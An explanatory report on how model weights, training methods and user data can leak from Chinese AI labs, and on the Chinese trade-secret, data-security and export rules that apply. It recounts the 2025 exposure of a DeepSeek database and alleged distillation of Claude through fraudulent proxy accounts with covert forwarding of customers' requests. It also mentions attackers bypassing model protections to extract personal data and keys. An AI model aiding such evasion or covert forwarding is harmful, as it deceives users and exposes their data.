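# How Chinese AI labs' data, models and know-how leak, and the laws and company measures that protect them

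## What do Chinese AI labs have to protect, and how can it leak?

Chinese AI labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train large AI models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text, images and code and can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Six labs matter most here. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, builds models in a research division named Seed. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, maker of GLM) and MiniMax are younger firms whose main business is their models. Z.ai and MiniMax are already on the stock market, and Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* says DeepSeek and Moonshot may follow.

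The six labs earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* (2026), a Turkish report on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the six labs' combined AI revenue at about $11 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $105 billion for the two American companies. Almost everything such a lab could lose is information, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

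### What the labs hold

The easiest asset to picture is the file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest Chinese models have more than two trillion of them. During training, a lab also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights. Anyone who obtains a finished file can run the model at once, train it further for their own purposes, or sell access to it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, points out that they can do this without any research of their own. A checkpoint is somewhat less useful, but someone with enough chips could resume training from it. The lab cannot recall a copied file, and the harm to the lab shrinks only as newer models make the copied one obsolete.

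The source code around a model consists of the programs that clean data, spread training over thousands of chips and serve answers to customers. A rival who takes this code avoids the work of developing it, and an attacker can search it for security holes. The lab can repair the holes and change any passwords in the code, but the rival still benefits from the lab's engineering work.

An architecture is the design of the calculations inside a model. Training methods are the recipe for producing a model, and they specify which data to use, in what order and with which settings. A stolen recipe doesn't include a working model, but it can improve many later ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore judge some methods to be, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model. Using a recipe takes chips, data and skilled engineers, so one that is valuable to a rival lab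 may be useless to a lone hacker, except to sell. The most valuable ideas can also be very small. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A lab can't retrieve such an idea once it leaks. Even without a leak, the idea may lose its value, sometimes within weeks, if a competitor discovers it independently.

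Training data includes text and code that a lab has collected or bought, and examples that people have written or graded for it. Someone who copies this data could train a model on it or study how the lab selects it. As with weights, the lab cannot undo the copying. According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), Chinese trade secret rules can now protect training datasets and the records of an algorithm's successive versions.

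Users' prompts and files differ from a lab's other assets because the lab holds them for other people. Users paste contracts, code and details of their illnesses into chatbots. Anyone who obtains this material could use it to blackmail users, spy on their employers or train models. Users can't replace a diagnosis or business plan after a leak, as they could a password.

Labs also keep unpublished results, including test scores, plans for the next release and records of failed experiments. Those failures can be expensive. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, which it said excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Outside analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, though that hardware also serves other projects. A rival who read the records of failed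 experiments would know which dead ends to avoid. The rival would keep that knowledge, but the lab's later publications might make it worthless.

Finally, labs have to protect the experience in their researchers' heads, such as a feel for which settings make a training run collapse. A competitor acquires it by hiring those researchers. Unlike when a file is copied, the old employer then loses some of the knowledge and can rebuild it only by training or recruiting someone else.

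### Open weights and distillation

Most of the leading Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. These open-weight models are rarely fully open source. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), the labs usually keep private the training data, the training code and the preprocessing pipelines, which remove duplicates, filter out poor material and mix the rest in the right proportions. Somebody who downloads the weights can run the model, adapt it and inspect its architecture, and may infer some of the methods behind it. However, they cannot repeat the training from the beginning, and they do not get the recipe for the next model.

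The lab does give up control over who sells its current model. According to Epoch AI figures reported by DonanımHaber, eight providers offered Z.ai's GLM-5 on the marketplace OpenRouter on 16 September 2026, some at lower prices than Z.ai's, and outside providers handled 75% of the model's use there over one 24-hour period. An outside host offered DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 87% below the official price. ChinaTalk describes labs as giving up revenue in exchange for worldwide adoption and brand recognition.

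Labs differ in what they keep private, and they sometimes publish working software too. Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the system it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. A lab cannot make such software secret again after releasing it.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a lab that wants a small model to be good at school algebra could send 50,000 problems to a stronger model, store the worked solutions, and train the small model to produce them. The small model can then solve similar problems, even though nobody at the lab has seen the stronger model's weights or training data. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model is contested. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI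 ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese labs are widely believed to owe much of their recent progress to distilling American models, and that several of the leading labs deny this.

Chinese labs face the same exposure. A lab that offers its model only as an online service can at least watch for suspicious patterns of queries and close the accounts sending them. Once a lab publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines and collect as many answers as they like without the lab seeing.

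### The channels

RAND's study lists 44 ways an outsider might obtain an AI developer's methods without permission. The list covers advanced AI developers in general, and its ratings are based on the judgement of 20 experts. The study is good evidence of how losses can happen, but it offers little evidence of how often they happen at Chinese labs.

In an intrusion, an attacker exploits a software flaw, tricks an employee into giving up a password, or plants malicious code in a free software component that the lab uses. A lab can also misconfigure a server and leave a database or storage folder open to the internet by mistake. The experts judged that even the weakest attacker in the study, one person with several days and a budget of at most $1,000, could exploit misconfigurations and exposed passwords.

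Insiders already have access. Some copy files to a private account or take a bribe, and others talk too freely at a conference or a party. The workshop participants ranked these human risks above every other category of threat. A job change is harder to classify, since a researcher may move to a rival lawfully and still take confidential details along with ordinary skill. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026), China's Trade Secret Provisions, the market regulator's rules in force since 1 June 2026, let former employees use general knowledge and industry experience.

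Outside AI tools are a newer source of leaks. An engineer who pastes unreleased code into another company's chatbot, or lets its coding assistant read the project's files, sends that code to the other company's servers. For labs that want to withstand well-resourced state attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include in their benchmark a ban on coding assistants that run outside the lab's own machines. Separately, outsiders can query a public model and use its answers to distill it or try to reconstruct it.

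In the remaining cases, the lab's owners hand over the technology themselves. They may license code, weights or methods to a foreign customer. If they sell the company, the buyer gets all of these and usually the staff too. Moving the company abroad can be a step towards a sale. Manus, an AI agent startup, began in China and moved to Singapore, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. According to The Straits Times' *China adds data and AI to trade secret rules to block leaks*, Beijing ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo the $2 billion purchase.

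### Whose interest is at stake

The Chinese state objected to the sale of Manus, although the owners had agreed to it and nothing had been stolen. At least three parties can be harmed when information leaves a Chinese lab, and their interests sometimes conflict. The lab wants to keep commercial secrets but also to be free to publish or sell when that benefits it. Users want privacy. The Chinese state wants to keep important technology and sensitive data from foreign governments and competitors.

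Under Article 29 of the Data Security Law, China's main statute on the subject, a company that suffers a data security incident must promptly notify users and report to the authorities (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021). Article 35 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crime, subject to strict approval procedures, so the state may be able to obtain a user's chats even if they are safe from hackers. Article 36 forbids anyone to give data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval, so a lab with customers overseas could face a foreign order that it is not allowed to obey.

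Similarly, under the Trade Secret Provisions, it is generally not infringement to lawfully disclose a lab's trade secret to state bodies in order to expose a crime or safeguard national security.

### Ordinary, important and core data

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which is broad enough to include model weight files and chat logs. The law grades data by the harm a leak or misuse could do.

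*Core data* has the strictest protection. Article 21 describes it as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Violating the rules for core data can bring fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan, and criminal charges if the violation is a crime.

DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026) describes *important data* as data on particular topics, groups or regions, or data of a certain precision and scale, that may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health or safety if it is leaked, destroyed or misused.

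*Ordinary data* is everything else. A national standard in effect since October 2024 calls this "general data". Linklaters' *China* (2024) notes that the standard normally doesn't class data as important if it affects only individual people or organisations. One person's conversation with a chatbot about an illness would then usually count as ordinary data, however private, and that person would be protected mainly by privacy law.

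The definition of important data is vague, and it can cover some of a lab's own property but not the rest. The standard's examples include trade secrets of key businesses, source code related to export-controlled items, and data that may affect the security of AI. Companies must determine whether they hold important data and report it, and the authorities then confirm or reject the finding. A company with confirmed important data has to keep it on systems with a higher security rating, audit them every year, and get approval before sending the data abroad. Morgan Lewis' *China Publishes Finalized Regulation for Administration of Network Data Security* (2024) reports that a company handling the personal information of more than 10 million people must meet some of the same requirements. A popular chatbot can easily pass that number.

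Local lists now give firmer guidance on transferring data abroad. Beijing's list covers 612 data fields in nine sectors, including AI, and has been extended from the city's free trade zone to the whole municipality, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing*.

### Who makes and enforces the rules

Four agencies come up repeatedly in this report. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces trade secret rules outside the courts, and its local offices can inspect premises, seize property and fine offenders up to 5 million yuan. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls technology exports. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services and coordinates the rules on sending data abroad. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning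 agency, leads security reviews of foreign investment, including the one that reversed the Manus sale.

Their documents differ in legal force. The national legislature passes laws, such as the Data Security Law. Administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below these laws. One example is the network data regulation, which Xinhua's *China issues regulations on network data security management* (2024) announced and which took effect in January 2025. Rules issued by a single ministry or agency rank lower still. English titles often make these ranks unclear. Many commentators call the Trade Secret Provisions "regulations", but China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) classes them as a departmental rule, which cannot widen the scope of the law they implement, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

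In Announcement 48 of 16 October 2026, MOFCOM proposed export licences for certain AI technology, including weights, checkpoints and source code. This proposal binds nobody until the responsible body adopts it. However, the same notice required companies to register exports of the listed technology from that day, whether they license it abroad, sell it, or pass control of it to a foreign owner.

The table matches each channel with the main measures against it.

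| Channel | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Ban on obtaining trade secrets by electronic intrusion | In force since 1 June 2026 |
| Misconfigured servers | Duties to secure data, repair leaks and report incidents | In force since 1 September 2021 |
| Insiders | Ban on unauthorised copying and on bribing staff for secrets | In force since 1 June 2026 |
| Job changes | Confidentiality duties after departure; SAMR campaign against "malicious poaching"; travel limits for some researchers | Duties in force; campaign began in June 2026; press reports describe the travel limits |
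| Outside AI tools | Ban on unauthorised transfers of secrets to storage outside the lab's control; company rules on tools | Ban in force since 1 June 2026; company rules vary |
| Queries to a public model | Terms of use, account limits and monitoring | Company measures |
| Licensing abroad | Registration with MOFCOM; export licence | Registration in force since 16 October 2026; licence for the newly listed AI technology proposed |
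| Sale or relocation | NDRC security review; registration when control passes to a foreign owner | Review in use; registration in force since 16 October 2026 |

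## How has sensitive data leaked from Chinese labs?

The two best-documented leaks from Chinese labs exposed users' conversations rather than model weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek accidentally left a database open to the internet. In 2026, if Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot deliberately sent customers' requests to an American model without telling them.

### The open DeepSeek database

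DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. Researchers at the security firm Wiz checked how well the company protected its systems and, within minutes, found a database that required no password. They first found about 30 publicly accessible web addresses under DeepSeek's domain. Most looked harmless, such as those for the chatbot and the developer documentation. The researchers then checked for open ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections. Two of the addresses had unusual ports open, and these led to the database.

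The database ran on ClickHouse, a program that companies often use to store logs, and it accepted commands typed into a web browser. One table held more than a million log entries, which contained users' chat messages in readable text, secret keys that programs use in place of passwords, and details of DeepSeek's internal services and folders.

Wiz found that the opening gave visitors full control of the database, not just the ability to read it. It warned that an attacker might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server itself, depending on DeepSeek's configuration, but the researchers chose not to test this. They did not report finding any model weights.

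Wiz alerted DeepSeek immediately, and DeepSeek closed the database promptly, though Wiz did not say exactly when. Wiz published its findings on 29 January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported them two days later.

It is still unclear whether anyone else accessed the database before Wiz, which offered no evidence either way. The researchers used routine methods that criminals and intelligence services also know, so earlier access is quite possible. The oldest log entries date from 6 January, but they don't show when the database became reachable, because companies often delete old logs. Wiz also did not estimate how many users' messages the logs contained.

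### Customers' requests sent to Claude

Anthropic does not allow people in China to use its Claude models. On 10 September 2026, it accused seven Chinese labs of using Claude anyway, through fraudulent accounts and middlemen, in order to distill it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also alleges that two of the labs, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges to train those models.

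One example involves engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. Anthropic's description of DeepSeek's methods implies that a request of theirs travelled as follows:

1. An engineer asks for help in a coding tool, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, after setting it to use a DeepSeek model. The tool sends the question to DeepSeek along with any code or files the model needs to see.
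2. DeepSeek's software searches the incoming request for strings of text that identify the coding tool, and tags the user.
3. DeepSeek selects some of the tagged users and forwards their requests instead of processing them itself. The requests go through a proxy service, a middleman that controls large numbers of Claude accounts under false names.
4. The request reaches Anthropic's servers, where Claude Opus, one of the company's stronger models, writes an answer.
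5. The answer returns by the same route, and the engineer takes it for DeepSeek's.
6. DeepSeek keeps exchanges of this kind as training material.

At least two companies besides DeepSeek have handled the request. The proxy service may be the least trustworthy, since Anthropic says the operators often save and sell the conversations that pass through. Anthropic also alleges that SenseTime, another of the seven labs, bought training transcripts that intermediaries collected this way.

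The police engineers' tool used national identity numbers to compare a person's movements with police records. Anthropic did not say whether the requests included real citizens' records or only the tool's code. DeepSeek also allegedly forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry, including working login details for a government database. In another case, an employee of a Chinese technology company asked DeepSeek to analyse internal documents that set out the full specifications, staffing structure and strategic aims of the company's flagship AI programme. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded these to Anthropic too.

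Users of Moonshot's Kimi exposed equally sensitive data. One user, who Anthropic believes probably had ties to the People's Liberation Army, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned enterprise disclosed internal code and working credentials from several major Chinese companies.

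According to Anthropic, Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models but saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude. Many of these conversations came from services that let developers choose among models from different companies, which are popular in the United States and Europe. The replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic said it had no indication that the sessions exposed the data of people from the United States.

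The table gives the size of each campaign.

| Lab | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Alleged use of the lab's own customers' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | None alleged |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Forwarded requests and showed customers Claude's answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Forwarded requests and showed customers Claude's answers |
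| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | None alleged |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed saved conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure | No period | None alleged; bought transcripts from outside vendors |
| MiniMax | No figure | No period | None alleged; ran a proxy service for American models through a shell company |

These totals cover everything that Anthropic attributes to a lab's distillation, so they are not counts of leaked customer requests. For Moonshot, Anthropic identified almost 300,000 customer requests forwarded through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. It gave no separate figure for DeepSeek's customers.

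Anthropic competes with these labs and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the accusations. Its evidence is strongest on what the requests contained, because they arrived on its own servers. It had less direct evidence of what happened inside the Chinese companies, and it acknowledged that it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding.

Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not immediately respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation charges as having no basis in fact or law. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) describes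 that statement as a response to US officials' accusations about the copying of American models. The ministry's statement did not address what had happened to Chinese users' data.

### The regulator's response

The CAC, China's internet regulator, began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over possible leaks of users' data after Anthropic's accusations, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Other press accounts rely on that one report. The Standard's summary of it adds that CAC officials interviewed senior executives and staff at both companies' offices to find out how serious any violations were. Beijing reportedly feared that military, policing and corporate information had reached the United States.

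The CAC first summoned all seven companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) quotes a reporter at The Information, who wrote that the regulator then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Alibaba was not the focus, although its campaign was more than six times the size of Moonshot's.

*La Cina indaga su DeepSeek e Moonshot* (Bai, 2026) argues that Anthropic objected to Claude's answers going into Chinese models, while the CAC was concerned about Chinese users' requests going to an American company. That fits the treatment of Alibaba, since Anthropic did not accuse it of forwarding customers' conversations.

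Xiaomi's case suggests that the CAC's concern may be narrower still, and that it worried most about what the United States might learn about the Chinese state and its companies. Anthropic also accused Xiaomi of sending users' conversations to Claude, so Xiaomi would have been an obvious third target if the CAC had mainly wanted to protect users' privacy. But Anthropic gave no examples from Xiaomi involving the Chinese police, army or state companies, and many of the conversations came through services popular with foreign developers. The CAC has not explained its choice of targets, so this is an inference from press reports.

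When Stan wrote on 22 September, the CAC had not yet decided on a penalty and neither company had commented publicly. No outcome had become public by early December. DeepSeek could still do business abroad in the meantime. According to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a Chinese state media account reported on 23 October that DeepSeek had completed the new registration for releasing and licensing its models overseas. The Ministry of Commerce handles that registration, so completing it doesn't show that the CAC had cleared the company.

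Anthropic has made the practice harder by detecting and blocking more of the traffic. IBTimes UK reports that early evidence suggested the company's new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. This protects Claude's answers better than it protects the Chinese customers, because a forwarded request is already on Anthropic's servers by the time the company blocks it.

### Consent, transfer rules and penalties

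Chinese law has rules for both episodes, and the ones described here are all in force. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021, the CAC's current provisions on cross-border data flows in March 2024, and the amended Cybersecurity Law on 1 January 2026.

A user's request may contain personal information, such as a name, a phone number or a record of someone's movements. Under Article 23 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that gives such information to another company must disclose the recipient and the purpose to the person the information is about, and get that person's separate consent. Article 39 sets similar conditions for recipients abroad. Separate consent means agreeing to that particular transfer, so accepting the general terms of service is not enough. A Kimi user who didn't know that Claude was involved could not have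 given separate consent.

The lab cannot easily pass these duties to someone else. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide for foreign companies, *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), China's interim rules on generative AI make the provider of a public AI service responsible for the personal information it handles. The rules also treat a company as a provider if it offers a model to other businesses through an API, a connection between programs.

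Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to use personal information without consent when a contract makes this necessary. A lab might argue that it had to forward the request to fulfil its contract with the user, but this argument looks weak here because the user had asked for a different model and the lab allegedly kept exchanges for training.

Even with consent, a company may need official clearance or a formal contract before it sends personal information abroad. The 2024 provisions set the thresholds for companies that don't run critical infrastructure, counting from 1 January each year:

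- A company that sends ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people needs no special procedure.
- Between 100,000 and one million people, or for sensitive personal information about fewer than 10,000, it must sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient or obtain certification.
- Above either of those upper limits, it must pass a CAC security assessment.

Anthropic did not estimate how many people's information Moonshot and DeepSeek sent in total, so it is unclear which threshold they would have reached. The standard data protection contract was hardly an option, though, because a lab that used Claude through false accounts could not have signed one with Anthropic.

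Any amount of important data needs a security assessment. A company doesn't have to apply for one if no authority has told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important, and Moonshot could try to use this exception. Moonshot might say that it didn't know what its customer would upload. If the footage from around military sites was a state secret, the customer probably broke the law by uploading it to a commercial chatbot, whether or not Moonshot forwarded it.

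The possible fines differ a good deal between the laws.

| Breach | Provision | Fine for the company | Fine for the managers responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandling personal information, including sending it abroad unlawfully | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | Up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct the breach; in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases 100,000 to 1 million |
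| Sending important data abroad unlawfully | Data Security Law, Article 46 | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; in serious cases 1 million to 10 million | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases 100,000 to 1 million |
| Failing to protect data | Data Security Law, Article 45 | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; 500,000 to 2 million after a large leak or a refusal to correct the breach | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; 50,000 to 200,000 in the graver cases |
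| Failing to secure a network | Amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | 10,000 to 50,000 yuan; up to 500,000 if harm results; 500,000 to 2 million after a large leak; up to 10 million in the gravest cases | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if harm results; up to 1 million in the gravest cases |

In serious cases under Articles 46 and 66, the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence. For a large lab, the privacy law poses the biggest financial risk, even if the regulator's main concern is state data. A company with a turnover of 2 billion yuan could be fined 100 million yuan for mishandling personal information, ten times the maximum for exporting important data.

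The amended Cybersecurity Law was not yet in force when DeepSeek's database was exposed in January 2025. The old version capped the fine for an ordinary network operator at 100,000 yuan, although the Data Security Law already allowed up to 2 million yuan after a large leak. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law also required DeepSeek to notify the authorities and the people affected of any actual or possible leak. It could skip telling the people affected if its countermeasures effectively prevented harm. It therefore matters whether anyone had copied the data before the database was closed, because closing it would do nothing about those copies.

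The CAC does punish similar failures at smaller companies. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), published five days after Anthropic's accusations, describes ten recent cases without naming the companies or giving the size of the fines. A data company in Anhui had left test data in database software with a known type of flaw that allowed unauthorised access, and somebody stole more than 2,400 audit reports, contracts and other internal files. The CAC's local office fined both the company and the manager in charge. The CAC also fined a hospital in Henan that had 700 unrepaired security holes, along with the manager in charge there. The notice mentions no theft at the hospital, so poor security can be enough for a penalty even without proof that anything was stolen.

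Two other cases in the notice resemble the routing affair. A Shanghai company had been sending users' names, phone numbers, passwords and other details to a data centre abroad since 2022 without applying for a security assessment, and was fined. A Jiangsu company ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other firms' models. It received only a warning, for skipping the safety assessment required of public AI services.

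Police inspections in 2026 found the same weaknesses across the industry. On 6 December the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security announced that some AI companies' privacy agreements did not match how they handled data, and that some had failed to get separate consent, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. More than 200 AI services had not followed the national scheme for grading and protecting computer systems. Most operators had focused their security effort on stopping models from giving unsuitable answers, and lacked verifiable controls over where data went. The bureau also found that attackers could bypass some models' protections and obtain personal information, secret keys or internal login details, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports. The bureau did not name any companies, so these findings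 don't show whether DeepSeek or Moonshot had such problems.

### Staff and outside AI tools

Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models and to research model architecture. SenseTime allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor training runs, and Z.ai allegedly used it to score and filter training data. If this is true, the three companies showed a foreign competitor some of the training know-how that Chinese law is supposed to help them keep secret.

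No single rule bans employees in China from using AI tools at work. A tool that a company provides only to its own staff generally falls outside the interim rules on generative AI, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the laws on personal information, data security and trade secrets still apply. An engineer who pastes a customer's records into a foreign chatbot may therefore be exporting personal information, and pasting in unreleased code may breach the trade secret rules. Within those laws, each company has to decide which tools to allow.

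A company ban on foreign tools would not have stopped the technology company's AI plans from reaching Anthropic, because the employee who sent them believed they were going to DeepSeek, a Chinese provider. Running one of DeepSeek's open-weight models on the company's own servers would have been safer, because the documents would have stayed there and DeepSeek could not have forwarded them.

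## When does Chinese law treat model weights and training methods as trade secrets?

Chinese law protects confidential technology as a trade secret only if the owner has taken suitable steps to keep it confidential, so a lab strengthens its legal position by keeping its code and weights on its own servers. Unreleased weights, training methods and even records of failed experiments can qualify, but the protection doesn't cover anything the lab has already published.

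### Why labs rely on secrecy

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to use an invention for up to 20 years. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for other engineers to carry it out, and the patent office publishes the description. A lab that patented its best training method would therefore reveal it to every competitor, including those in countries where the lab had no patent. The lab would also struggle to enforce the patent because competitors train their models in private, so it could rarely tell who was using the method.

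A lab can't patent a bare algorithm, only a technical solution that combines the algorithm with technical features, according to the Shanghai market regulator's guide *人工智能行业企业商业秘密保护指南* (2024). China's trial guidelines on AI patents, *人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）* (2024), do cover applications about algorithms and models themselves. A patent may therefore suit an architecture that the lab intends to publish anyway, provided the lab applies for the patent before publishing.

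Weights are a poor fit for patents. In *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, a Chinese law journal article on the legal status of weights, Liao (2026) argues that they solve no technical problem by themselves. Nobody knows their values until training ends, so they could appear in a patent only as an example of a broader design.

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, such as the text of a program, but not the idea itself. A competitor who studied a lab's data-cleaning program and wrote different code to do the same job would probably not infringe the copyright. Copyright may not protect weights at all. Training software sets them automatically, and they are numbers with no meaning a person can read. Developers influence the result by choosing the data, but as Liao points out, they don't control which numbers come out, so it is hard to call them authors.

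Trade secret protection has none of these obstacles. It requires no registration or publication, and it lasts as long as the information stays secret. It can also cover one useful module of an unfinished system. But it works only against people who obtain or use the information improperly. Another lab that independently develops the same training method may use it freely, whereas a patent would have let the first lab stop it.

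Liao thinks trade secret law is also a poor fit for weights, partly because many developers now release their models openly. He or she proposes a new exclusive right to weights, which developers would hold for ten years and which would still allow research, evaluation and safety testing. Shao (2025), in *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案*, similarly wants a future AI law to define what model developers own. Neither proposal is law, so for now a lab that wants to keep its weights to itself depends mainly on secrecy.

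### What changed in 2026

The Trade Secret Provisions took effect on 1 June 2026, replacing rules from 1995. SAMR first published a draft in 2020 but paused the work until the legislature revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law in 2025, according to CMS's *China Released Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2026). Article 5 lists data, algorithms, computer programs and code among the technical information that can be trade secrets. Global Times reports that SAMR justified the update by pointing to the growing value of such digital assets and to more frequent hacking and data scraping.

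Some coverage suggested that algorithms and data had no protection before the rules. MLex's *China expands trade-secret rules to cover algorithms, data and failed research* (2026) said the rules broadened protection to cover all three "formally", and Mok's *Provisions for the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2026) said SAMR had extended protection to data and algorithms.

The 2019 version of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law already covered algorithms, data and computer programs, because it protected technical, business and other commercial information without excluding any kind of technology. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court expressly listed all three in a judicial interpretation, a binding guide to how courts apply a law. In a case brought by a news app's owner in 2021, a Shenzhen court protected the app's recommendation algorithm as a trade secret. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (Wu and Zheng, 2026),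 an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, describes the ruling as the first of its kind in China.

Protection for failed experiments also predates the 2026 rules. The statute used to require a trade secret to have practical utility, which made it hard to protect results that didn't work, but the legislature removed that condition in 2017, as China IPR explains. In 2024, the Shanghai guide told AI companies that data from failed tests might qualify.

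The changes in 2026 were therefore narrower. They added "code" to the list as a separate item, explicitly mentioned failed experimental data, and gave SAMR's officers detailed modern instructions to replace a text written before most Chinese companies were online. According to Hogan Lovells' *China updates administrative trade secret protection* (2026), officials had previously treated digital assets inconsistently. The law that courts apply did not change. Xu (2026), in *China's Biggest Trade Secret Reform in 30 Years*, adds that SAMR dropped separate provisions on software infringement from the final version.

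### The three-part test

To be a trade secret, information must be unknown to the public, have commercial value, and be protected by suitable confidentiality measures.

Under Article 6, information is unknown to the public if, at the time of the alleged infringement, people working in the field don't generally know it and can't easily get it. Someone who copied a model's weights a month before their release would have taken a trade secret, even though anyone could download the same file later. Common industry practice doesn't qualify, nor does anything that has appeared in a publication, at an exhibition or in another public source. However, new information that a company creates by organising, improving or processing public material can qualify.

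A training method can have commercial value before it earns any money, because potential value counts. Article 7's examples of commercial value include lower costs, more users and a shorter development time. Interim results and failed experiments also count if they bring this kind of advantage.

The confidentiality measures in Article 9 have to be reasonable given the nature of the secret, its commercial value, and the form in which the company stores it, but they don't have to be impossible to defeat.

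### Confidentiality measures inside a training cluster

A training cluster is the set of linked chips, often thousands, on which a lab trains its models. The Trade Secret Provisions don't mention clusters, so the right-hand column below gives examples of how a lab might apply each kind of measure to one. Several of the examples follow the advice in the Shanghai guide.

| Measure listed in Article 9 | Example in a training cluster |
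|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements or contract clauses | Engineers, data-labelling firms and equipment suppliers sign before they get an account |
| Company rules, training and written notices | Staff receive a list of the datasets, settings and checkpoints they must keep confidential |
| Restricted or separately managed premises | Only named staff can enter the machine room, and visitors have an escort |
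| Tiered access, data masking and activity logs for remote and cross-border work | An engineer abroad can fix a data program without seeing the real training recipe |
| Marking, classifying, isolating or encrypting secrets, or limiting who can reach them | The lab encrypts unreleased weights and stores them apart from its public models |
| Limits on using, accessing, storing or copying from devices | The cluster blocks USB drives and bulk downloads |
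| Return and deletion of secrets when staff leave | The lab closes accounts, cancels access keys and checks laptops for copies |

Article 9 also allows other reasonable measures. The measures for remote and cross-border work are the main addition to those the courts already recognised, and they matter to labs whose researchers log in from home or an overseas office.

Tiered access means giving accounts different levels of permission. A network technician might be able to restart machines but not open the folder of checkpoints. A researcher who works on images could read the image data but not the recipe for the language model. Perhaps only three people could export a finished weight file. The Shanghai guide recommends writing down which permissions each job needs, requiring written approval for anything extra, and checking regularly that each account's permissions still match its holder's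 job.

To mask data, the lab replaces sensitive values with blanks or invented ones. (The official Chinese text uses the term 数据脱敏, which some translations render as "data anonymization", although the data need not be about people.) An engineer in Singapore fixing a fault in the data-mixing program could work with made-up proportions and documents. Masking is little use for weights, because changing enough of the numbers to hide them would break the model. The lab could instead keep the model on its own servers and let the engineer send it questions.

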